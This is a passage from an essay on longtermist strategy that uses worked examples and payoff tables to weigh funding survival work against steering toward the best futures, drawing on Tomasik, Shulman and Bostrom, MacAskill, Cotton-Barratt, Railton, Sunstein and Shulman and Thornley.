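Other people's disagreement might also make Ana less confident. In the same discussion, a commenter asked whether you should doubt your values if two-thirds of humanity rejected them after thorough reflection. If there are moral facts, disagreement from that many careful people is some evidence that you have made a mistake. Someone who thinks of her values as just the things she cares about has less reason to change them, but she may doubt that she would still care about the same things if she reflected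 as carefully as the others did.

### Survival as common ground

Harling's other reply is that people with slightly different values who all work on existential risk are almost engaged in moral trade. Each gives up the chance to promote a favourite future in return for the others doing the same, and they all work on survival instead, which benefits everyone.

Suppose Ana and Ben are now both certain of their values, and each can fund one project. A project can add 10 points either to the chance of survival or to the chance that survivors choose its funder's preferred future, at the expense of the other's. The starting probabilities are the same as before. Ana and Ben each rate their own best future at 1, and the other's best future and extinction at 0. The table gives the expected value of the future for each of them.

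| What they fund | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both fund survival | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ana promotes her future, Ben funds survival | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Ana funds survival, Ben promotes his future | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Both promote their own futures | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If both fund survival, its probability rises to 80 per cent, and each gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If both promote their own futures, their efforts cancel and each gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. So both are better off if they both fund survival. But whatever Ben does, Ana gets slightly more by promoting her own future, and the same is true for Ben. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. To cooperate, they need an agreement, or at least some trust.

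If promotion were half as effective, they wouldn't need either. Ana would get 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 by promoting her future while Ben funded survival, but 0.40 by joining him. Both would then choose survival for their own reasons.

In other cases, joint survival work is worse for at least one of them. So far, Ana could gain only what Ben lost. Suppose instead that survivors have a 20 per cent chance of choosing each of the two futures, and a 60 per cent chance of settling for a future that both Ana and Ben consider worthless. If each promotion project shifts 10 percentage points from the worthless future to the one it promotes, promoting both futures gives each of them 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, whereas joint survival work gives each of them 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each should then promote their own future, and neither has any reason to object. This may be closer to reality if Forethought is right that most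 surviving futures would fall far short of the best.

A difference in influence can also prevent an agreement. In the original example, suppose Ana's project could shift the survivors' choice by 30 percentage points and Ben's by 10. If they competed, Ana would get 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, slightly more than she would get from joint survival work, and Ben would get 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Ben would have to offer Ana something extra to get her to cooperate.

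### The temptation to promote your own values

Effective altruists have long discussed the choice Ana and Ben face. Dickens (2015), in *On values spreading*, named reducing extinction risk and spreading good values as the two major ways to shape the far future. Brian Tomasik had already argued on his website, Reducing Suffering, that people with unusual values should usually prefer spreading values. He imagined someone who wants to fill space with hedonium. If everyone who competes to shape the future has an equal chance of deciding it, this person can expect a value of roughly P × U/N, where P is the probability that humans settle space, U is the number of people who want hedonium, and N is the number competing.

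For him, raising P by 1 per cent of its current value does as much good as raising U by 1 per cent. Tomasik thought a multimillion-dollar organisation would be lucky to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, but that a similar one might plausibly increase the number of hedonium's supporters by 1 to 10 per cent. Persuading 50 more people would add 1 per cent to a group of 5,000 supporters, while persuading 50,000 more would add only 0.1 per cent to a group of 50 million. The temptation is therefore greatest for people whose values are rare.

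If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would work on survival. Tomasik replied that most people already want to avoid extinction, for their own sake and their grandchildren's, and that altruists have little effect on the total risk. That may be a good answer to the worry about extinction, but rival campaigns can still waste effort by canceling each other out, as Ana's and Ben's do.

Tomasik later added a note saying that he now disagrees with the parts of the essay that encourage people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. He had at first resisted Paul Christiano's arguments, but came to think that compromise had more strategic value than he had realised. Christiano (2013) argued in *Against moral advocacy* that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Tomasik still defends persuasion that uses arguments and thought experiments to help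 people discover what they really care about. He thinks people should welcome this, whereas purely self-promotional campaigns use up resources that could have gone to projects that benefit everyone.

*Effective altruism and free riding* describes the same problem among donors. If each donor considers only her own values, donors will together spend too little on causes that many of them value and too much on causes that some of them consider harmful. One commenter objected that donors may all do better by acting separately if each donor's favourite cause is far better by her own standards than any compromise, and does little harm by the standards of the others. The commenter thought cooperation was more important between people who could do each other serious damage, such as a committed total utilitarian and someone who cares only about reducing suffering.

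Another commenter pointed out that cooperating with someone is worthwhile only if they notice and might cooperate in return. Two donors who know each other can do that, but a loose movement such as the one against climate change can't easily decide to reciprocate. Agreements among today's altruists also leave out animals and most future people, who have no resources to offer, so their interests count only if a participant cares about them.

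Tyler John, who defended steering against Manheim, also described trajectory changes as "just longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". He called this view cynical and oversimplified, but said it was roughly his own. He meant it partly as encouragement, because powerful people mostly compete for power they can use soon. Someone who wants to influence the distant future may therefore have few rivals, especially if her plan doesn't shift any power until later.

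Even without rivals, such a plan can harm other people's interests. If Ana quietly secures a law on simulated minds that takes effect in 200 years, Ben's best future becomes less likely, even if he never notices. But John's description doesn't fit every trajectory change. A treaty that gave the galaxies to one religion would be a power grab, but a fairer way to settle disputes over the galaxies might help people of every religion.

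### Survival is not neutral

Ben has so far considered the simulated future worthless. Suppose he comes to believe that simulated minds would be conscious and suffer terribly, and rates that future at −2. If he and Ana both fund survival, the future's expected value for him is 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = −0.4. If both promote their own futures, it is −0.3. Ben and Ana no longer share an interest in survival work, because every point she adds to the probability of survival makes the future worse by his standards.

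Some altruists hold views like this. Tomasik has mixed feelings about preventing extinction because settling space might cause suffering on an astronomical scale. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* examines possible negative futures and suggests that extinction might be the lesser evil. It was written by a team that had agreed in advance to argue that side and began with little background knowledge, so it is better evidence that people can make this case than that the case is strong. In the debate week's *Discussion Thread*, one voter thought the value of survival was positive but not robustly so, and that improving the future was more robustly good, if that was possible.

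Survival at least leaves people free to decide later. If they discover that settling space would cause great suffering, they can choose not to do it, whereas nobody can undo extinction. But *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* concludes that this option value is small, even though the paper favours survival work overall. There is good reason to agree, because the people most likely to recognise and abandon a terrible plan are thoughtful and humane and would probably have made a good future anyway, while cruel or careless people wouldn't use the option.

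This also limits the reply from moral uncertainty. Survival helps us act on better values only if the survivors look for better values and can still change course.

### A bargain about digital minds

Ana and Ben could do far better by compromising than by competing or hoping to win. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and digital minds that could gain much more wellbeing from the same resources. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to the digital minds, and policy C, the compromise Daniel_Eth mentioned, gives 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans.

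Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that would benefit far more from them: A gives everything to humans, B gives everything to the digital minds, and C gives 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, Shulman and Bostrom think C may be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because 0.01 per cent of the enormous wealth digital minds could create would still be far more than humanity has today. So before anyone knows which side will prevail, both sides have reason to make C more likely and A and B less likely.

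Work on the quality of the future can be common ground too. If Ana has the utilitarian's values and Ben has the ordinary human ones, both would gain more from a reliable agreement on C than from all their survival work. With the agreement, and the chance of survival still at 60 per cent, Ana would get about 0.60 and Ben about 0.54, compared with 0.40 each from joint survival work without an agreement. A project that only made such an agreement more likely could also be worth funding. Raising the probability of agreement by about 21 percentage points would do as much for Ben as raising the chance of survival from 60 to 70 per cent, and more for Ana.

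Like other trades between groups, this bargain depends on Ben's wants being easy to satisfy. It would also fail if he thought the digital minds would suffer, because C would then be nearly as bad for him as B. To address this fear, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a consensus policy should include measures against the efficient production of misery, even if humans have to give something up. Humanity can thrive without creating terrible lives, and people with many different values want to avoid them, so preventing such lives may attract wider agreement than ensuring humanity's survival does.

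The agreement would be harder to keep than to make, because digital minds could take the remaining 0.01 per cent once they vastly outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the agreement and would design later generations to want the same. They ask whether it is wrong to secure people's consent by designing their preferences, and note that many people would object to genetically engineering children to hold particular attitudes. A less controversial method might not keep the agreement stable, and neither side has much reason to agree to C if it expects the other to break the agreement.

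### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about which future is best may still agree on what would put society in a good position to choose one. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, so committing ourselves to one vision now would be a great mistake. He wants us to aim for viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) compares us to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can tell that climbing to higher ground would help.

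MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations have usually found their designs repellent. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without a larger plan. He thinks this approach won't be enough if superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at once. For example, people would have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser first, and they couldn't make that choice just by listing urgent problems.

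MacAskill bases his account of what viatopia would contain on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods" such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. To help a society choose well, he would also want people to be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments to win over time, and a wide range of futures to remain possible. Viatopia could, for example, take the form of the "long reflection", a safe period of debate about what a flourishing society would be, which MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed earlier.

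Because this list includes low catastrophic risk, much survival work is also work towards viatopia. Keeping options open and improving collective decisions should also appeal to people with many different values, though not to everyone. Someone certain that she already knows what is best may see further debate as a risk. Someone who fears astronomical suffering won't want every option to stay open, and would probably rather ban the worst ones permanently. MacAskill also wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so some decisions would have to be hard to reverse. He describes the list as provisional.

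Reflection may also fail to lead people to agree. If it does, a society can't be on course for a near-best future by both Ana's and Ben's standards unless one of them changes their mind or they find a bargain that satisfies both. MacAskill includes the ability to gain from trade among his primary goods, which helps with finding a bargain. But if both want every galaxy, no procedure can give both most of what they want, although they might still accept the result of a fair one.

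Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a similar target in *Beyond Maxipok* (2024). He thinks a civilisation must make many decisions correctly to get close to the best futures, and is very unlikely to do so by luck. Great futures will therefore come from a process that makes good decisions systematically. Such a process would also try to hand the future to a successor at least as good as itself, so good decision-making would probably continue once it was in charge. He calls this good reflective governance, and thinks we should try to make it more likely as well as prevent existential catastrophe.

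Cotton-Barratt mostly expects good processes to reach similar moral conclusions, but his argument needs only that we now have no strong preference among the processes that seem good enough. Ana and Ben could both accept a process without knowing whose side it would favour, if each trusted it more than a contest between them. Cotton-Barratt suspects that a fairly wide range of starting points would be good enough, and that the considered values of most humans wouldn't seem alien to him. He admits that this is an intuition rather than a careful argument. If he is wrong, people would have to fight over the choice of process just as they might have fought over the future itself.

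He also warns against choosing a process too soon. Other kinds of reflective government, such as a thoughtful dictatorship that never discovered what was valuable, would be just as stable. Since we don't know what a good process requires, we might leave out something essential. He would therefore avoid plans to establish one within roughly the next 20 years, about as far ahead as he thinks we can plan in detail. In the meantime, he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action throughout society, and study what good reflective governance might look like. He is sceptical of most other attempts to make permanent changes, because they may prevent people from reconsidering later.

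A year later, Cotton-Barratt described the situation as "sort of a race" to have a good process in charge before a bad one, which suggests that waiting is risky. But he thought a good process would need more powerful tools for reasoning and coordination, which people can develop before deciding how the process should work. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, a companion to *Beyond Maxipok*, therefore gives higher priority to AI that helps people become wiser, cooperate and reflect. These tools would also help people avoid extinction, so Ana and Ben could both fund them. They would have less reason to do so if only one side could use the tools, because a group that coordinates better than its rivals can more easily take power from them.

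## If the recommended action stays the same, does the reason matter?

A project to stop pandemics works equally well whichever future its donors hope for. But even if survival work is now the best thing a longtermist can do, whether she wants any good future or one of the best, her aim can still matter. Harling thought longtermists should keep their aim in mind, because reducing existential risk might later stop being the best route to the best futures. Their aim can also affect what they do in the meantime.

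### When to stop

Harling gave no example of such a change, but here is one based on the post's model, with invented figures. Clara wants one of the best futures and cares very little about lesser ones, while Dev thinks all good futures are equally valuable. They agree that survivors would have a 1 per cent chance of reaching one of the best futures. They also agree that a given sum of money would add 60 times as many percentage points to the probability of survival as to that 1 per cent chance.

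For Clara, a point of steering is worth p/p<sub>3</sub> times as much as a point of survival. If humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, this ratio is 50, and she should fund survival work, as should Dev. If the chance rises to 90 per cent, the ratio is 90, and she should fund steering. She should switch to steering when the chance passes 60 per cent. Dev should never switch, because moving survivors from one good future to another gains nothing by his standards.

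This assumes that survival work stays just as easy as the risk falls, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that a given sum always removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. When the chance of survival reaches 90 per cent, the risk has fallen from 50 points to 10, so the same sum removes a fifth as many points as before. Survival is then only 12 times easier to influence. On this assumption, Clara should switch when the chance of survival passes about 55 per cent. If she is still funding survival work at 90 per cent, her money does only about 13 per cent as much good, by her standards, as it would if she funded steering.

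She should also switch if the chance of survival stayed at 50 per cent but someone found a better way to steer, so that survival was only 40 times easier to influence. New evidence could also give her more reason to stay, for instance by showing that survivors were much more likely to reach the best futures than she had thought.

### Choices before the switch

Clara and Dev both fund survival work, but they may want different versions of it. Suppose a government plans a refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. Dev would choose whichever design made rebuilding most likely. Clara would also care who was in charge, because a military command that ran the refuge might go on to run the new civilisation. She might accept a slightly lower chance of rebuilding in return for a better constitution.

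Clara should also pay for research that Dev doesn't need. Suppose the chance of survival is 50 per cent and survival is 60 times easier to influence on average, but Clara is unsure how well steering works. It is equally likely to be half or one and a half times as effective as she assumes. If spending her whole budget on survival work is worth 60, spending it on steering is worth either 25 or 75, with an average of 50. Without more information, she should fund survival work.

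If a study would show how much steering is worth, Clara could steer when it is worth 75 and otherwise fund survival work, for an average of 67.5. It would therefore be worth spending up to a ninth of her budget on the study. Dev should pay nothing for it, because he would fund survival work whatever the result. He needs to know only how likely a catastrophe is and how to prevent one. Clara also needs to know whether survivors would converge on the best futures and whether an attempt to steer them would last.

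They may even disagree about whether a project has succeeded. Suppose a world government raises the chance of survival from 50 to 90 per cent, but imposes a rigid ideology that cuts survivors' chance of reaching one of the best futures from 1 to 0.4 per cent. Dev should consider this a success, but Clara should think it did harm, because the overall chance of reaching one of the best futures has fallen from 0.5 to 0.36 per cent. If they ran a foundation together and reported only the fall in existential risk, Clara couldn't tell from the reports that, by her standards, her money had made things worse.

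### Following a rule instead

Clara might still do better if she stopped thinking about the best futures and followed Maxipok. Philosophers distinguish a criterion, which determines which action is best, from a decision procedure, which a person uses to choose. A good criterion can make a bad decision procedure. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) discusses the "paradox of hedonism", in which a man whose only ultimate aim is his own happiness ends up less happy than people who care about their friends and projects for their own sake.

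Railton makes a similar distinction within consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Under subjective consequentialism, people should try to work out which available action would do the most good, and then do it. Under objective consequentialism, an action is right if it would in fact do the most good, however the person came to choose it. Railton defends the "sophisticated" consequentialist. *The Alienation Objection*, an online introduction to the debate, describes this person as committed to an objectively consequentialist life but not especially concerned about thinking like a consequentialist.

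In the same way, Clara could judge actions by whether they lead to the best futures and still use Maxipok as a rule of thumb for choosing between them. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some of the best actions do little to prevent catastrophe. If so, Maxipok will sometimes give the wrong answer, but people might still choose better with it than without it.

People who judge for themselves do better than those who follow a rule of always funding survival work only if their judgement is good enough. Suppose again that survival work is worth 60 to Clara and steering is worth either 25 or 75, but no study is available. If she judges for herself which is better, and is right with probability q, she achieves 42.5 + 25q on average, so she has to be right more than 70 per cent of the time to do better than the rule. If she knew her judgement was less reliable than that, she could ignore it,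 so the rule mainly protects people who overrate their judgement. That is a real danger when the question is about the far future, because nobody will be able to show them that they were wrong.

But Clara still needs her original reason to know when to give up the rule. Railton describes a husband who acts for his wife's sake, but who would consider ending the marriage if over time it proved inconsistent with his happiness. His commitment is real, though conditional. Clara could likewise follow Maxipok for years without thinking about its purpose, provided she occasionally checks whether it still serves that purpose. She would have reason to check after a large fall in existential risk, or when considering a plan that reduces risk by permanently changing how people live, as in Strong World Government.

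Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object to Railton's account of friendship. They argue that the problem lies partly in the conditions that govern a consequentialist's friendships, so changing the motive doesn't solve it. Someone who would drop you as soon as the friendship stopped producing the best results may not be much of a friend, however warmly he feels about you now. This objection is serious for friendship, but it doesn't carry over to rules of thumb, because nobody owes them loyalty.

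Clara could also choose a different rule, such as the suggestion in *Beyond Existential Risk* that we "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". She would then reject the strong world government. But she would have to recognise a lock-in before it happened and judge whether it was bad, which is harder than judging whether a vaccine makes extinction less likely. Maxipok is easier to apply, though less so when the catastrophe is a permanent dictatorship, which is itself a lock-in.

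### Agreeing without a shared reason

Groups have a further reason to leave their ultimate aims out of a decision. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on a general theory. For example, some supporters of a law to protect endangered species think we have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that obscure species will provide medicines. They can all vote for the law without deciding who is right.

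Sunstein argues that judges depend on such agreements because they have to decide many cases quickly, with colleagues whose basic values differ from theirs. They also show each other respect by not attacking those values unless a case requires it. Sunstein quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought people with different ultimate standards could often agree about "secondary ends".

Clara, Dev and a neighbour who simply doesn't want to die could agree in this way to fund a system for detecting new viruses. They could even agree on the principle that governments should detect outbreaks early. If Clara insisted that they also endorse her hopes for distant galaxies, she would gain nothing and might lose the neighbour's support.

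The agreement may not last, though. If chemists learned to make every useful natural compound without wild species, people who had wanted the medicines would no longer have a reason to protect those species. Similarly, once the detection system worked well, Clara might want to spend the next grant on steering, Dev on the remaining risks, and the neighbour on a local hospital. A court can deal with each new case as it comes, but an institute that hires researchers for 20 years has to make some later choices in advance, so its founders have more reason to discuss their aims at the start.

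Sunstein also describes people who agree on a general principle but not on what follows from it, such as people who all think murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. "We should make the long-term future go well" is a principle of this kind. Clara and Dev could both accept it and still disagree about every steering project. They would probably cooperate better if they agreed on a list of particular projects, with a date for reviewing it.

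### A similar dispute about longtermism

Effective altruists have had much the same argument about longtermism itself. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that longtermism can lead to different conclusions from thoughtful concern for the near term, but that the differences rarely affect practice. Unaligned AI, pandemics and nuclear war could kill you and everyone you know within decades, so you don't have to care about the year 30,000 to want to prevent them.

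To make the two views diverge, Alexander imagined a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and having a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations. A longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander admitted that he had made the first option certain only to make the sums work, since there is almost never a sure way to save a billion people from poverty.

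In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) reach a similar conclusion about government policy. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on measures such as vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety. They judge that this would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. On cautious assumptions about what Americans will pay to avoid death, those lives are worth $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about 80 per cent of the benefit.

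The tenth of a point is a guess, and Shulman and Thornley think half a point is more realistic. With their other cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the test if the true figure were below about 0.06 of a point. If they are right, governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would spend much more, build refuges, and probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics. They expect these changes to reduce existential risk only a little further, partly because each precaution makes the others less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance reduces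 the risk by half a percentage point, but halving the other as well reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill accepted that strong longtermism and a weaker version usually recommend the same actions "on the current margin". But he doubted that longtermists and people who care about the near term really agree about what is best to do. Even if they do, he wrote, this is "a very fragile state of affairs", which could easily change as more money goes into existential risk or as the evidence changes. He therefore wanted longtermists to promote their goals rather than their present means. People who eat less meat for their health, for example, may replace beef with chicken, which does not help someone who wanted fewer animals to suffer. Someone who works on AI only because it might kill her may lose interest if progress slows. If she decides that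 the risk is small, she may even want to speed AI up for its benefits.

Clara and Dev's agreement is fragile for the same reason, and Shulman and Thornley's policy could end it. If governments funded every precaution that passed the policy's test, the chance of survival would rise and the best survival projects would no longer need donors. Clara might then have to switch.

The two disputes differ in other respects. Preventing a pandemic would save billions of living people whatever happens in the far future, so a longtermist who came to doubt her views about the future would still have a strong reason to do it. Her two reasons are largely independent, but Clara's main reason and Dev's are not. If the best futures are a million times as good as ordinary ones, the ordinary ones account for only about a ten-thousandth of the value Clara places on survival. If she stopped believing that the best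 futures were possible, she would have to lower her estimate of the value of survival work enormously. She might still carry on, because a billion years of ordinary life is worth a great deal.

The table compares Clara and Dev with someone who cares only about people alive today. The rows on nuclear war, AI and pandemics, and refuges follow Shulman and Thornley's reasoning and extend it to Clara. The row on space follows from Harling's model.

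| Project | Only people alive today matter | Dev: any good future | Clara: one of the best futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear war | Strong case, since billions could die | Weaker case, since civilisation would probably recover | As for Dev, but stronger if war would leave worse societies to shape the future |
| AI safety and pandemic defence | Strong case | Strong case | Strong case |
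| Refuges | Weak case, since few people would fit | Strong case | Strong case, depending on who runs them |
| Fair rules for settling space | Almost none | Only if they prevent a catastrophe | Potentially strong case |

Dev sometimes has more in common with people who care about the present than with Clara. One commenter on Alexander's post imagined choosing between a guarantee that humanity survives on Earth for 5 billion years and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of a glorious future and a 99 per cent chance of extinction. Clara might take the gamble, but Dev would refuse it, as would nearly everyone alive today. Alexander's question therefore leaves out one of the most important disagreements among longtermists.

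Alexander was also writing mainly about how to persuade non-philosophers. He said that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so. His advice is compatible with Harling's, because Clara can talk to her neighbour about vaccines and still remember why she funds them.

Shulman and Thornley give a reason for sticking to a policy after it stops being best for one's own aims. They think longtermists should commit to asking governments only for what passes a cost-benefit test that counts what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. They want longtermists to keep this commitment even after governments have funded everything that passes. Otherwise, other citizens might fear that longtermists would use political power to impose heavy burdens on them, and refuse to cooperate now. This is a good reason for Clara not to switch whenever her own calculation changes,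 if other people are relying on her. But the commitment covers only what she asks of governments, so she could still spend her own money on steering.

### How long can only the reasons change?

Given a particular person's options at a particular time, it can be true that only the reasons change. That is unlikely to stay true if survival work succeeds, because less risk will be left to remove, so survival work can't stay 60 times easier than steering forever. Clara must eventually switch to steering, unless nobody can steer at all or survivors are almost certain to reach the best futures anyway.

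She might also never reach that point, either because new technologies create threats as fast as people remove the old ones or because she runs out of time. A vaccine researcher ten years from retirement could reasonably expect survival work to be the best use of the rest of her career, but a foundation that plans to operate for a century has much less reason to assume this.

Someone who expects to switch later may have to act differently now. If Clara thinks steering will become the better choice in ten years, and it takes ten years to train researchers and find out which projects work, she should fund some of that preparation today. Most of her money could still go to survival work, but her budget would differ from Dev's.

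Dealing with survival first and steering afterwards also works only if the important choices come after the danger has passed. If people make permanent decisions about digital minds or the ownership of space while existential risk is still high, she will have to compare survival and steering before those decisions, because she may not be able to steer the future afterwards.
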